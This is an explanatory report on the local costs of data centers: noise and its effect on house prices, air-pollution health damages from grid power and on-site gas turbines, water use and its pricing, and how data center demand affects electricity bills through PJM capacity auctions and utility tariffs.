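Each doubling of sound energy adds 3 decibels, so eight equally loud data centers are 9 decibels louder than one. A rise of 10 decibels makes a sound seem about twice as loud. Noise could add up this way in Great Oak, a subdivision of 291 houses in Prince William County, Virginia. *Great Oak Status* (Browne, 2025), a resident's slides for a county advisory group, maps 25 data centers that companies are running, building or planning nearby. Together they could exceed a noise limit that each one meets on its own.

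Noise rules usually use A-weighted decibels (dBA), which give less weight to low-pitched sounds because human ears are less sensitive to them. Turner's opinion piece on Virginia's noise rules, *The thousand-dollar line* (2026), puts the reduction at about 39 decibels for a very deep hum of 31.5 hertz. In its *Prince William County Noise Ordinance Update* (2025), the county's noise consultant, Nelson Acoustics, warned that A-weighted readings regularly underestimate the impact of low-frequency noise. A typical wooden house with its windows slightly open blocks 25 decibels of sound at 1,000 hertz but only 11 at 31.5 hertz, so the people inside hear mainly the rumble. The C-weighted scale (dBC) gives low-pitched sounds much more weight than dBA does.

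A decibel figure also means little by itself. *Noise & Infrasound*, the town of Linn Valley's guide for residents, advises asking how far the meter was from the equipment, which scale it used, whether it recorded a peak or an average, and which machines were running. A reading taken on a cool January morning could miss most of the noise the same fans make on an August night.

### Readings at people's homes

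The data centers nearest the Great Oak subdivision belong to Amazon Web Services (AWS) and are about 600 feet away. Residents have complained of a constant hum since 2022. Nelson (2025), in *Great Oaks Sound Monitoring*, reported several days of readings taken outside four homes in April 2025. The A-weighted levels were almost the same at each pair of homes and rose and fell with traffic. The C-weighted levels differed between homes and didn't always follow the traffic, which suggested that the data centers were adding 2 to 4 decibels at low frequencies.

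Every location also had a steady 55-hertz tone, at about 51 decibels outdoors and an estimated 39 indoors. On the A-weighted scale, the indoor tone is 14 dBA, far below the 30 dBA that the World Health Organization recommends as a limit for sleep. Nelson still thought residents could probably hear it and might find it annoying. He judged the indoor low-frequency noise tolerable by day and borderline at night.

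The April readings can't show how loud the data center was in its first years, because AWS had replaced its fans in 2023 and added baffles in October 2024. Potomac Local's *Data center noise still shakes homes in Great Oak* (2025) reports that the changes cut the noise by about 10 decibels, though residents still find it intrusive and some say objects in their homes now rattle.

Gas turbines can be audible much farther away. People half a mile from the Vantage data center in Sterling, Virginia, can hear the whine of its turbines, according to E&E News' *One obstacle for Trump’s AI power pledge*.

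Acousticians often judge how much a noise will bother people by its day-night level, an average that adds 10 decibels to noise at night. For a constant noise, this level is about 7 decibels above the steady reading. Nelson Acoustics considers day-night levels above 60 decibels incompatible with living in a city, above 55 with living in a suburb, and above 50 with living in the countryside.

The same noise can pass one standard and fail another. Justified DataPower's *Raylan Data Center Noise Summary Report* (2026) predicts 45 to 49 dBA at four places near a proposed data center in Kentucky and finds this acceptable under a federal guideline. If that noise continued day and night, its day-night level would be 52 to 56 decibels, above the consultants' limit for rural areas at all four places.

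Nelson Acoustics also forecast the share of residents who would be highly annoyed, meaning roughly those willing to organize or go to court. Prince William County's old limit allowed 55 dBA at night, equivalent to a day-night level of 65 once the hum is counted. The consultants' proposed limits would have lowered that day-night level to 56.

| Day-night level | Suburb, new noise | Suburb, long term | Countryside, new noise | Countryside, long term |
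|---|---|---|---|---|
| 56 decibels | 15% | 10% | 25% | 15% |
| 65 decibels | 40% | 25% | 55% | 40% |

Even under the stricter limit, one in ten suburban residents would be highly annoyed. According to Turner, the county raised all the recommended limits by 6 decibels and later made them advisory.

### What a decibel costs

There are no good estimates yet of how much each decibel of data center noise lowers house prices, so the usual substitute is research on airports and roads. The economist Jon Nelson reviewed airport studies in 2004 and estimated that each decibel lowers a home's value by 0.5 to 0.6 percent in the United States. Ian Bateman and colleagues reviewed road-traffic studies in 2001 and found an average loss of 0.55 percent per decibel, with estimates from 0.08 to 2.22 percent.

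For a $350,000 house and a rise of 5 decibels, the average gives:

$350,000 × 0.55% × 5 = $9,625

At 5 percent interest, that is about $480 a year. The loss would be $1,400 using the lowest road estimate and $38,850 using the highest, so even the traffic studies leave its size very uncertain.

Applying the traffic and airport studies to data centers adds more uncertainty. Cooling fans keep running at night, when traffic dies down. Most of the studies also use A-weighted levels. If new fans made the low-frequency noise 12 decibels louder but raised the A-weighted level by only 1 decibel, the formula would give a loss of $1,925, no matter how much the noise disturbed the family's sleep. Many studies also count only noise above 50 or 55 decibels, so they provide little evidence about a quiet farmhouse where the level rises from 35 to 45.

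If data center noise lowered house prices by as much per decibel as traffic noise does, it would take a rise of 13 decibels to explain the 7.2 percent loss that Schlauch and Greenhill found within a mile of large data centers. Few houses a mile away can have had such a rise. Either buyers dislike the hum of a data center more than traffic noise, or much of the loss comes from other things, such as the view or the fear that the site will expand.

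Reducing the noise can cost far more than it is worth by these studies' estimates. The former president of Great Oak's homeowners' association estimated that AWS spent roughly $40 million on its fixes, a figure AWS has not confirmed. That would be about $137,000 for each of the 291 houses. If the houses were worth $600,000 each and each decibel of reduction raised their value by 0.55 percent, a 10-decibel cut would be worth $33,000 a house, or $9.6 million in total.

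On those figures, AWS could have saved money by paying the residents. But the $33,000 reflects what buyers pay for quiet, and many of the residents might have demanded much more to put up with the noise. Designing equipment to be quiet from the start is usually cheaper than replacing it later. Nelson Acoustics adds that people who have lived with too much noise may become more sensitive to it, so a late fix may have to reduce the noise to a lower level than would have been acceptable at the start.

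A claim for a 5-decibel rise also requires proof of the earlier sound level. Turner found that no locality in Virginia makes developers measure the existing sound at a site, though this costs only a few thousand dollars.

### How exhaust becomes a dollar figure

Data centers cause air pollution through the distant power plants that supply them, turbines on or near the site, and backup diesel generators. The pollutant with the highest health costs is usually fine particulate matter (PM2.5), particles small enough to pass from the lungs into the blood. Some of these particles come straight from a chimney, while others form downwind, often many miles away, from gases such as nitrogen oxides and sulfur dioxide.

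Muller (2026), in *Measuring the Impact of Data Centers in the United States Economy*, estimated the damage from the grid electricity that about 2,800 American data centers used in 2025. Muller first estimated each one's electricity use, assuming that it ran at 55 percent of capacity, and multiplied this by the average emissions per megawatt-hour of the power plants in its region. An air-pollution model then predicted how much PM2.5 those emissions added in every county. For each age group in a county, the number of deaths is:

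deaths = population × normal death rate × (1 − e^(−β × added PM2.5))

Here β is the proportional increase in the death rate for each extra microgram of PM2.5 per cubic meter of air. Researchers estimate it from studies that follow large groups of people for years. Suppose a county has a million residents, 1 percent of whom die each year, and data centers raise its PM2.5 level by 0.1 micrograms per cubic meter. If β is 0.006, close to the value in the older study Muller relies on, the added pollution causes about six extra deaths a year.

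Muller values each death at about $10 million, the value of a statistical life. This figure is based on what people pay to avoid small risks, not on what anyone would accept in exchange for their own life. If 100,000 people would each pay $100 to avoid a 1-in-100,000 chance of dying, they would together pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. At that value, the six deaths would count as $60 million, or $60 per resident.

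Muller estimates total gross damages of $24.6 billion in 2025. About $20.0 billion of this is climate damage from greenhouse gases, which affects people worldwide, most of them in the future, so a host community has no special claim to compensation for it. The other $4.6 billion is damage from local air pollution, which falls largely on big cities such as Houston, Dallas and Chicago because so many people there breathe the slightly dirtier air.

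The $24.6 billion includes damage from data centers that don't run AI, and cryptocurrency mines account for about a quarter of it. Muller cites an estimate that AI used 15 percent of data centers' electricity, which would make AI's share $3.7 billion, including roughly $0.7 billion for local air pollution. AI's share has probably grown since, and planned data centers of all kinds could increase the total damage by 85 percent.

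The estimate depends heavily on a few assumptions. Valuing a ton of carbon dioxide at $50 instead of $190 cuts the total to $9.9 billion. Using a different long-term health study raises it to $30.7 billion. That whole increase is in air pollution damage, which rises from $4.6 billion to about $10.7 billion, because the health study doesn't affect the climate damage. The choice between two respected health studies would therefore more than double the compensation owed to people who breathe the pollution.

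### Damage per data center

*The Environmental Costs and Geography of U.S. Data Center Expansion* (Hernandez-Cortes, Meng and Weber, 2026) estimates that data centers that opened from 2010 to 2023 each caused an average of $1.2 million a year in local air pollution damage. For those opening from 2024 to 2030, the average is $4.9 million. The increase comes from the newer data centers being larger, with an average capacity of about 100 megawatts, up from 21, while the damage per megawatt hardly changed.

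The $4.9 million works out to roughly $8 per megawatt-hour, while Muller's figures imply about $18. One reason may be that Muller used the average emissions of all the power plants in a region, while Hernandez-Cortes and colleagues used marginal emissions, those of the plants that produce more when demand rises. Marginal emissions better reflect what one new data center adds. But the ones used here are for the 2023 grid, and a company that needs hundreds of megawatts may keep an old coal plant open or lead someone to build a new gas plant.

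Hernandez-Cortes and colleagues also separated the growth in data centers from changes in where companies put them. Growth accounts for about 97 percent of the expected rise in pollution from 2024 to 2030. They conclude that steering data centers to other places would do little, but their calculation supports only the narrower claim that the moves companies have already planned make little difference. A policy that moved many data centers to cleaner grids could still matter, because in their data the damage from a megawatt-hour ranges from under $4 in the cleanest region to $17 in the dirtiest.

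### Who lives nearby

Developers are planning data centers in less densely populated places than before. Data centers that opened from 2010 to 2023 are in census tracts averaging 1,534 people per square kilometer, according to Hernandez-Cortes and colleagues. The average for those planned for 2026 to 2030 is 383, about a fifth of the density of tracts without data centers. Fewer people will hear each site, but those who do will be used to more quiet. Rural counties may also have fewer planners and lawyers to negotiate for them.

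Hernandez-Cortes and colleagues found no general pattern of data centers being placed in poor or non-white neighborhoods, where power plants and waste sites have often gone. Census tracts with data centers from 2010 to 2023 had a median income of about $95,000, compared with $86,000 elsewhere, and the same poverty rate. Planned data centers are also in slightly richer tracts than average.

The evidence on race is more mixed. In tracts where data centers opened from 2010 to 2023, 50 percent of residents were non-Hispanic white, compared with 58 percent elsewhere, and chance is unlikely to explain the gap. The gap was smaller and not statistically significant for 2024 and 2025. It reverses for planned sites, where 60 percent of residents are non-Hispanic white, compared with 58 percent elsewhere. These averages can hide unfairness in particular places. They also describe people who live near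 data centers, who may not be the same people who breathe pollution from the power plants that supply them with electricity.

### The dispute over one set of turbines

Generating power on-site brings the exhaust much closer to neighbors. According to *Temporary gas turbines powering a US AI data center* (2026), developers' planned gas-fired capacity for data centers nearly doubled in the first half of 2026, to 189 gigawatts. Nearly half of the proposed equipment pollutes more per unit of electricity than the most efficient gas plants.

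The Vantage data center in Sterling runs on eight gas turbines while it waits for a grid connection. *Air Quality, Health, and Economic Impacts of the Vantage Data Center Facility* (Cork and Dominici, 2026), a study for an environmental group, estimates that the site would cause 3.4 to 6.5 early deaths and $53 million to $99 million in health damages a year if it emitted as much as its permit allows. That is at least ten times the average that Hernandez-Cortes and colleagues found for a new data center on grid power.

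The damage is spread over millions of people, so it is small for each person. PM2.5 rose most in Sterling, by an estimated 0.137 micrograms. With the same β and death rate as in the example above, that increase causes about $80 in damage per resident each year. Neighboring Fairfax County, which has more people, had 38 percent of the total exposure. If damages are proportional to exposure, Fairfax bears $20 million to $37 million of them a year, although it doesn't host the data center or collect its property tax.

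*Stationary Source Assessment (SSA) Response to Health Impact Claims* (2026), by Virginia's environmental regulator, DEQ, argued that the estimate was at least ten times too high. It noted that in 2025 the site emitted 69 percent of the PM2.5 and 47 percent of the nitrogen oxides its permit allows. Scaling the damages down by those percentages gives roughly $25 million to $68 million. The PM2.5 correction is uncertain because DEQ had no chimney test for PM2.5 and instead multiplied the turbines' running hours by the permitted rate.

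The regulator's larger correction is less well supported. At one location near another proposed plant, the air model InMAP predicted at least five times as much PM2.5 as the regulator's preferred method. But Cork and Dominici used InMAP only to map the pollution. They calculated the deaths and dollar costs with a different tool, COBRA, so an error in InMAP doesn't affect those figures. The regulator thinks COBRA is probably even less accurate, but that could make the estimate too low as easily as too high.

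The regulator also noted that PM2.5 at the nearest monitor fell by about 1.8 micrograms in 2024, the year the turbines started. But wildfire smoke had made 2023 unusually bad, and a drop that large would hide an increase of a tenth of a microgram. The regulator added that harm is uncertain where the air already meets the federal standard, whereas Cork and Dominici cite studies of millions of older Americans that found harm below it. The regulator says it has no expertise in calculating health impacts. The true figure could still be well below $25 million, but the regulator's response doesn't show that it is.

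According to the site's records, its diesel generators, which run only for tests and emergencies, produced just 0.5 of its 38.9 tons of PM2.5 in 2025. But they produced 17.7 of its 44.7 tons of nitrogen oxides, a large share given how little they ran.

### Turbines across a state line

The Colossus 2 data center in Memphis, Tennessee, gets power from a gas plant about a mile away in Southaven, Mississippi. Its owner, xAI (now SpaceXAI), began running turbines on trailers at the plant in late 2025 and had 69 by August 2026, according to *Quantifying AI data center nitrogen oxide (NOx) emissions from space* (2026), which used a NASA satellite to detect and measure the plant's nitrogen oxide emissions. *Temporary gas turbines powering a US AI data center* describes a pollution hotspot that crosses the state line and that existing monitoring does not track.

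Earthjustice, an environmental law group, argues that xAI broke federal law by running 27 turbines at its Southaven power plant without an air permit, and says they could emit more than 1,700 tons of nitrogen oxides a year. Mississippi's regulators said those turbines did not need a permit. They later approved 41 turbines for the plant (Floodlight, *Mississippi regulators greenlight xAI’s Southaven power plant despite strong public opposition*). In November 2026 a federal court allowed a lawsuit over the turbines by the NAACP, a civil rights group, to go ahead (Ireland, 2026, *Mississippi Court Rejects SpaceX’s Bid to Toss Out Southaven Turbines Lawsuit*).

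The Southern Environmental Law Center's *New study finds proposed xAI gas plant could worsen regional air pollution* (2026) describes a study it commissioned from Cork's firm. The 41 permanent turbines would cause an estimated $30 million to $44 million in health damages a year. In some communities, PM2.5 would rise by 0.5 micrograms, or about $300 per person a year by the formula above. Two of the four worst-affected communities are in Tennessee, and Mississippi's regulators are not responsible for their residents' health.

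The Federation of American Scientists' *Advance AI with Cleaner Air and Healthier Outcomes* gives a much higher figure for the turbines at xAI's earlier Memphis data center, up to $160 million a year, assuming they emit up to 2,000 tons of nitrogen oxides. But AM 920 The Answer's *Air quality analysis reveals minimal changes after xAI data center opens* reports that researchers who combined several kinds of measurements found little change in nearby air quality after the data center opened. Both could be right, because nitrogen oxides can form particles far downwind. However, the neighborhoods closest to the site have no permanent monitors, and the $160 million figure depends on the turbines emitting close to the assumed maximum.

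Installing pollution controls may be better than paying for the damage, but a host state can have too little reason to require them. *Temporary gas turbines powering a US AI data center* found that the benefits of one control exceed its cost over a new turbine's whole service life, but not if the turbine stays only temporarily or if one counts only in-state damage.

Suppose a control costs $10 million and prevents $3 million of damage a year, including $400,000 in the host state. Over 20 years it prevents $60 million of damage. Over two years it prevents only $6 million, so a regulator who expects the turbines to leave by then won't require it. A regulator who counts only the host state's residents won't require it even if the turbines stay for 20 years, because it prevents only $8 million of damage in the state.

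### How much water cooling takes

A data center's water withdrawal is the amount it takes from a river, an aquifer or a utility. Its water consumption is the part it doesn't return, mainly because that water evaporates. Evaporating a liter of water removes about 0.67 kilowatt-hours of heat, so a 100-megawatt data center that removed all its heat by evaporation would consume roughly 950,000 gallons a day.

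The site would have to withdraw more water than it evaporates, because evaporation leaves minerals behind and the operator has to drain some of the water before the minerals clog the equipment. If the operator drains one gallon for every three that evaporate, the site withdraws about 1.27 million gallons a day and sends 320,000 of them to the sewer. A company that reports consumption and a utility that reports withdrawal can therefore give different figures for the same site.

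Many data centers use less water than this because they can rely on outside air in cool weather. But their demand peaks on hot afternoons, when people are also watering their lawns. Utilities size pipes and treatment plants for those days, so an annual total can make the burden look smaller than it is.

Closed-loop cooling recirculates the same water past the servers. If fans and chillers then release the heat into the air, the site consumes very little water, but generating the extra electricity they need can consume water at a power plant in another river basin. Some closed loops instead pass their heat to an evaporative tower outside, and those sites can still consume a great deal. A council told that a site uses closed-loop cooling should therefore ask how the heat leaves the site.

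Large data centers can use a lot of water. Google's data centers in The Dalles, Oregon, used about 355 million gallons in 2021, more than a quarter of the city's water, according to figures the city released after a legal fight with a newspaper. Google reported that its site in Council Bluffs, Iowa, consumed about 1 billion gallons in 2024, enough to supply roughly 9,000 homes for a year at 300 gallons a day each. It would take more homes than that to match the site's consumption, because most of the water people use indoors returns through the sewer.

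In a study of American counties, Alvarez and colleagues found that data centers led to a sustained rise in withdrawals for public water supply. The rise includes water for the new businesses and workers that data centers attract, not just cooling water. It excludes any water that data centers pump from their own wells.

### What the water is worth

A data center that pays the normal water rate may still leave other customers with part of the cost. Utilities usually set rates to recover their average cost, and new supplies tend to cost more than old ones. Suppose a utility spends $30 million a year to deliver 10 billion gallons, and charges $3 per thousand gallons. A data center then asks for another billion gallons, which requires a pipeline and treatment plant costing $10 million a year:

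new rate = $40 million ÷ 11 billion gallons = $3.64 per thousand gallons

The data center pays $3.64 million for water that cost $10 million to supply. Other customers pay the remaining $6.36 million through higher rates. The utility could avoid this by charging the data center directly for the new equipment.

The data center's water rate may still leave out the value of the water itself. Many utilities take their water from a river under an old right and never bought it, so customers pay only for pumping, treatment and pipes. In a dry year, though, each extra gallon the data center uses may be taken from a farm or a stream.

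Where people can trade water rights, the prices give some idea of what water is worth. An index of California trades rose from about $490 per acre-foot (326,000 gallons) in December 2020 to more than $1,000 during the drought of 2022. Per thousand gallons, that is an increase from about $1.50 to more than $3, before treatment or delivery. A utility's rate might hardly change over the same period.

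Permanent water rights can be worth much more. In northern Colorado, a share in the Colorado-Big Thompson water project that yields about 0.7 acre-feet a year sold for around $60,000 in the early 2020s. At 5 percent interest, owning that share costs about $13 per thousand gallons, several times the rate in the example. That figure probably overstates what the water is worth in any one year, because growing cities buy rights early, expecting them to become scarcer.

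The prices paid in water sales are also a poor guide to the harm done to people outside the sale. A farmer who sells water to a data center has agreed to the price, but the farm's workers, the local equipment dealer and people who fish in the river have not. In much of the eastern United States, people seldom trade water, so there is no market price to use.

Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta have promised that by 2030 they will return more water than they consume, at least for their data centers. To do this, they pay for projects such as repairing leaks, restoring wetlands and helping farmers irrigate with less. If the projects are in other river basins, a company can meet its target across all its sites while one town's aquifer keeps falling.

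Location within the basin matters too. Water restored downstream doesn't help a town upstream, and extra water in a river may never reach the aquifer that supplies a family's well. Repairing a city's pipes leaves more treated water for its customers, but if the leaks had been refilling the aquifer, some of that extra water would otherwise have supplied wells. The season can matter as much as the location, since a restored wetland that reduces spring floods may not help a well that runs dry in late summer.

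## What data centers add to other customers' electricity bills

Data centers' electricity use is metered, but researchers disagree about whether it raises other customers' bills. The independent monitor of the largest American power market attributes $6.3 billion of charges in one auction to data centers, while a national study finds that data centers made household electricity slightly cheaper. Much of the disagreement arises because the two findings cover different years and power systems.

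### How one customer changes everyone's bill

A new data center can change other customers' bills through the price of energy, the price of capacity and the cost of the grid.

The energy portion of a bill pays for the electricity itself. Grid operators run the cheapest power plants first and add more expensive ones as demand rises. In a regional market, the most expensive plant running usually sets the price for all of them, so extra demand can raise the price of every kilowatt-hour in that hour.

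Extra demand can also raise the capacity price, which every supplier, including the owners of decades-old plants, receives for being available at peak times.

Grid costs are the costs of lines, substations and transformers. Regulators divide them among customers, and a data center can pay part of the existing costs or add new ones.

Suppose a utility sells 10 billion kilowatt-hours a year and needs $1.2 billion to cover its costs, so customers pay 12 cents per kilowatt-hour on average. A data center then buys another billion kilowatt-hours a year at a discounted bulk rate of 8 cents, for a total of $80 million. Supplying that power adds $40 million a year in fuel and other running costs.

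If the utility has spare plants and lines, the remaining $40 million helps pay for equipment that other customers were already paying for, and their bills fall. If it has to build a plant and a line that cost $70 million a year, the data center costs $110 million a year to serve, and other customers cover the $30 million shortfall. If the data center then closes and nobody else wants the power, the other customers owe the whole $70 million a year.

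| Situation | Data center pays | Added cost | Others' average price | Change for a household using 10,000 kWh a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spare plants and lines | $80 million | $40 million | 11.6 cents | −$40 |
| New plant and line | $80 million | $110 million | 12.3 cents | +$30 |
| Data center closes, new plant and line remain | $0 | $70 million | 12.7 cents | +$70 |

The utility in this example owns its plants and charges customers what they cost. Where suppliers sell through a market, other customers can lose money even if the data center pays full price for everything it uses. Suppose a region's existing customers need 100,000 megawatts of capacity, and a new 1,000-megawatt campus pushes the auction price from $200 to $210 per megawatt-day (the price of keeping one megawatt available for a day):

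campus pays: 1,000 × $210 × 365 = $77 million a year

others pay extra: 100,000 × $10 × 365 = $365 million a year

The campus pays the same price as everyone else, but the increase costs the other customers almost five times the campus's own capacity bill. The $365 million goes to the owners of existing power plants.

### What the auctions in PJM show

PJM Interconnection, the largest American grid operator, serves 67 million people in all or parts of 13 states and Washington, D.C. The State of New Jersey's *An Investigation of PJM’s Capacity Market* (2026) gives the prices from its last five main capacity auctions:

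| Twelve months starting in June | Price per megawatt-day |
|---|---|
| 2024 | $28.92 |
| 2025 | $269.92 |
| 2026 | $329.17 |
| 2027 | $333.44 |
| 2028 | $325.00 |

PJM reported in July that it bought 138,318 megawatts in its latest auction for a total of $16.4 billion (PJM, 2026). Joseph Bowring, president of the market's independent monitor, Monitoring Analytics, told the trade publication Utility Dive that data centers were responsible for $6.3 billion of this, or 38 percent. Over the last four auctions, he attributed $29.4 billion of the $63.6 billion total to data centers. The monitor calculates such figures by comparing an auction's actual cost with what it would have cost without the data centers' demand.

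The $6.3 billion averages $94 for the year for each of PJM's 67 million people, though businesses and the data centers pay much of it. One energy executive estimated that a 10-megawatt factory's monthly capacity charge would rise from about $6,000 in 2024 to $70,000 in 2028, according to Utility Dive.

The total cost to electricity customers is large compared with the harm to neighbors. Schlauch and Greenhill estimate the national loss in housing wealth at $20.6 billion, or about $1 billion a year at 5 percent interest. By the monitor's figures, data centers cost electricity customers in one region six times that much a year. But each neighbor whose house falls in value loses far more than each electricity customer does.

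Much of the money is for data centers that don't exist yet, because PJM buys capacity in advance based on forecasts of demand. In the December 2025 auction, the monitor attributed $6.5 billion of the cost to data centers, including $6.2 billion for ones not yet built, according to Utility Dive. If some of them never open, customers will still have paid the higher price.

The monitor's figures don't rule out other causes of the price increases. *The Data Center Chessboard Has No Pause Button* (Depp, 2026), an opinion piece against moratoriums, cites a study by the consultancy E3, funded by a data center trade group. E3 attributed about half of the first big price jump, in the auction for 2025, to growth in peak demand, mainly from data centers, and the rest to plant closures, rule changes and other limits on supply. When supply is short, either one more plant or one less data center would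 lower the price, so there is no single correct way to divide the increase between supply and demand. The monitor takes the supply of plants as given and estimates how much data centers added.

PJM also warns that the $16.4 billion is not what customers will pay, because some utilities own plants or have long-term contracts that protect them from the auction price. But the monitor's total covers only capacity, and Bowring says data centers have raised energy and transmission costs too. All wholesale power in PJM cost $67 billion in 2025, up 54 percent from 2024, according to Utility Dive, although fuel prices also affect that total.

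Price caps have limited how much bills have risen. The auction for 2026 would have cost $3.2 billion more without a cap, according to Utility Dive. But once the price reaches the cap, more demand produces a shortage instead of a higher price. PJM's July auction fell 6,831 megawatts short of what PJM needs to meet its reliability standard, so customers are paying the maximum price for a system with a greater risk of blackouts.

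High prices are supposed to attract new power plants, which would eventually bring prices down. But in July, new plants and upgrades to old ones supplied only 525 megawatts, or 0.4 percent of the total. New Jersey's report attributes this to uncertainty about how much data centers will grow and about PJM's plans to change its market. So far, most of the extra money has gone to plants that were already running.

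### Why other studies find lower prices

*Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?* (Watten, Bistline and Blanford, 2026) provides the most direct evidence that data centers lower bills. It compares residential prices across 48 states from 2015 to 2024. Two of the three researchers work at the Electric Power Research Institute, which gets much of its funding from utilities.

Data centers may choose states where power is cheap, so the researchers needed an instrument, as Alvarez and colleagues did for house prices. They used the length of highway in each state under the 1947 plan for the interstate system. Long-distance fiber often follows highways, and data centers are built near fiber. The researchers argue that, with population and economic output held constant, the old highway plan should affect today's electricity prices only through data centers.

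In their model, doubling a state's data center capacity lowers residential prices by about 2.4 percent, or $3.60 on a $150 monthly bill. For 2019 to 2024, the reduction is 1.2 percent. They report 3.5 percent for a doubling, but because the model uses logarithms, that figure is the effect of a 2.7-fold increase.

The study is stronger evidence against a large price increase than for a decrease. Ordinary comparisons within states and a test of year-to-year changes both found almost no effect. The highway plan also doesn't change over time, so the method can only compare price levels between states. If the states with more highway already had cheaper power before the data centers came, that difference would look like an effect of the data centers.

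The study is also poorly suited to detecting what happened in PJM. Its data end in 2024, but customers didn't start paying the higher capacity prices until June 2025. A data center in Virginia can also raise the capacity price in both Pennsylvania and New Jersey, so a comparison between those two states would miss the increase. Watten and colleagues did test for effects on neighboring states, but the test was too weak to be conclusive.

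A Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory study using data through 2024 also found that data centers had reduced average prices. But it linked a large price increase in the Mid-Atlantic in 2025 to data centers, according to PYMNTS's *Congress, White House Try to Get Ahead of the Growing Local Backlash* (2026).

In their county study, Alvarez and colleagues found that electricity prices rose where data centers grew, the opposite of what Watten and colleagues found. Prices rose 0.9 percent for each 2.7-fold increase in data center revenue between 1995 and 2020, if the reported figure is a percentage. The unit may instead be cents per kilowatt-hour, because the paper lists the average price rise over those 25 years as 3.8 percent, which is far too low as a percentage but close to the actual rise in cents.

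In the county study, the effect almost vanished when counties were compared only with others in the same state. Perhaps data centers grew in states where power was becoming more expensive for other reasons. But utilities tend to charge the same rates across large areas, so comparing counties within a state could also hide a real increase. The study is therefore weak evidence either way.

Virginia's legislative auditor, the Joint Legislative Audit and Review Commission, found in its 2024 report *Data Centers in Virginia* that data centers were paying their share of costs under existing rates. But it projected that their growth could add $14 to $37 a month, before inflation, to a typical household's electricity bill by 2040, because the state would need so many new power plants and power lines.

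The auditor's two findings are compatible, and they show why spare capacity matters. In Watten and colleagues' model, a new customer lowers the average price if serving it costs less per kilowatt-hour than customers already pay. They estimate that wholesale power in the Northeast cost about 4 cents per kilowatt-hour around 2015, while customers paid more than 10. They calculate that a new plant would add less than 4 cents even with today's expensive gas turbines, so growth should still lower the average.

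But that conclusion assumes someone can build the plant. Watten and colleagues warn that backlogs for turbines and transformers, tariffs on solar panels and stalled federal approvals could reverse their result. They also note that in market regions, a large jump in demand raises payments to every existing plant that doesn't have a fixed-price contract, as in the $365 million example.

*Data Center Agglomeration and Power Infrastructure Capacity in the United States* found that more data centers were associated with more new generating capacity in the West and less in the Northeast. Nationally, the increase in capacity seemed to follow a county's first data center by about three years, though that estimate was imprecise.

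The most likely explanation for the conflict is that data centers lowered bills slightly, or left them unchanged, while the grid had spare capacity, and began raising them where supply could not keep up. Utilities that own their plants may still be able to pass on savings. Depp reports that Georgia expects to cut a typical household's bill by about $50 a year, largely because of new large customers, and that a Louisiana utility expects $2.65 billion in benefits over 20 years from serving one Meta campus. Both forecasts depend on the data centers staying and paying as planned.

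### Minimum payments and exit fees

A utility can protect its other customers with a large-load tariff, a set of rates and contract terms for very large customers. According to E3's count, which Depp cites, American utilities created at least 38 between 2018 and early 2026, 30 of them in the last two years of that period. Common terms include long contracts, upfront payment for construction, collateral, minimum bills and exit fees.

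In the earlier example, a fair tariff would charge the data center at least $110 million a year instead of $80 million, to cover $40 million in running costs and $70 million for the new plant and line. The data center would owe the $70 million even if its servers sat idle. If it left after year five of a 15-year contract, it would owe an exit fee of up to $700 million for the remaining ten years, minus whatever the utility could earn by selling the power to someone else. The utility would need collateral in case the company went bankrupt and couldn't pay the fee.

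Schmidt (2026), in the policy memo *No Free Ride*, also argues for charging companies for the capacity they reserve, not just the power they use. Utilities build enough capacity to meet the reservation, so if a company reserves 500 megawatts but uses and pays for only 200, someone else has to cover the cost of the other 300.

So far, the main effect of these tariffs has probably been to discourage speculative requests. In Ohio, the utility AEP introduced a tariff in 2025 that makes large new data centers pay for at least 85 percent of the power they reserve, for up to 12 years. Requests to connect then fell from about 30 gigawatts to 13. Speculative requests also appear to be common in Texas, where developers have asked to connect projects totaling 474 gigawatts, more than five times the state's record demand, and only 28 of 377 companies answered a state survey about their plans.

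It is less certain whether the exit fees work, because most of the tariffs are too new for a large customer to have left early. A utility's tariff also can't stop a data center from raising the regional capacity price. Even if the campus in the auction example paid in full for its own substation, line and capacity, the other customers would still pay the extra $365 million.

### Interruptible connections

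A grid needs enough capacity for its few hours of highest demand. If a 1,000-megawatt campus agreed to disconnect during the 50 hours of the year when supply is tightest, it could run more than 99 percent of the time without requiring any more power plants, and the capacity price would not change.

PJM proposed something similar for large customers that did not bring matching new generation. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates wholesale power markets, rejected most of the plan on October 9, 2026. FERC found that the plan intruded on the states' authority and appeared discriminatory, according to Howland's *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan* (2026). It accepted only a definition of "large load" and a registry of such customers, according to *FERC Practice* in the Troutman Energy Report, a law firm digest.

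An interruptible connection can save money for millions of customers but worsen air pollution for the data center's neighbors. Few companies will switch off their servers for an afternoon if they can run diesel generators instead, and power is often scarcest on hot days when the air is already bad. The connection contract should therefore limit how the data center powers itself during an interruption, or require batteries.

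### Data centers that bring their own power

A data center can avoid raising the capacity price if it adds as much supply as it uses. PJM's monitor has recommended making new data centers do this. According to the American Public Power Association, the monitor thinks this would limit or eliminate the effect of uncertain data center forecasts on other customers, though the effect of data centers already on the grid would remain.

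The supply has to be new. Microsoft signed a 20-year agreement that supports restarting a closed reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, which adds power to the grid. Meta signed a long-term agreement with the Clinton nuclear plant in Illinois, which was already running. Unless such a deal keeps an old plant from closing, it only reserves power that other customers were using.

In June 2026, PJM began matching large customers with suppliers for contracts that often last ten years or more. In November, FERC approved an Indiana arrangement in which a separate affiliate of the utility NIPSCO will supply large customers, so that the utility's ordinary customers don't take on the risk. These contracts may add a lot of supply, but the 525 megawatts of new capacity in July's auction suggest that little of it is ready yet.

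Data centers that generate power on-site can still add to other customers' costs, because many of them rely on the grid for backup. Those that burn gas also expose their neighbors to exhaust.

### The special auction for new plants

In January 2026, the White House and the governors of all 13 PJM states called for an emergency auction to get new power plants built. Under the original proposal, technology companies would bid for new plants to supply their data centers. PJM would instead buy the capacity itself, through contracts of up to 15 years, and pass on the cost, according to Patel's *PJM Widens Response to Data Center Load as Capacity Shortfalls Deepen* (2026).

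The hardest part of PJM's backstop auction plan has been deciding who pays. The first version divided the cost among grid zones and relied on each state to keep it off household bills, according to Howland's *PJM files backstop auction plan at FERC to meet capacity shortfall* (2026). If a state failed to do so, households in a zone with many data centers could have ended up paying for the data centers' power plants.

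On September 29, the day before bidding was due to open, FERC suspended the plan for five months over its cost allocation and two other financial rules. The Department of Energy backed FERC in *Energy Department Supports FERC's Call for PJM to Protect Ratepayers* (2026) and urged PJM to make large users pay.

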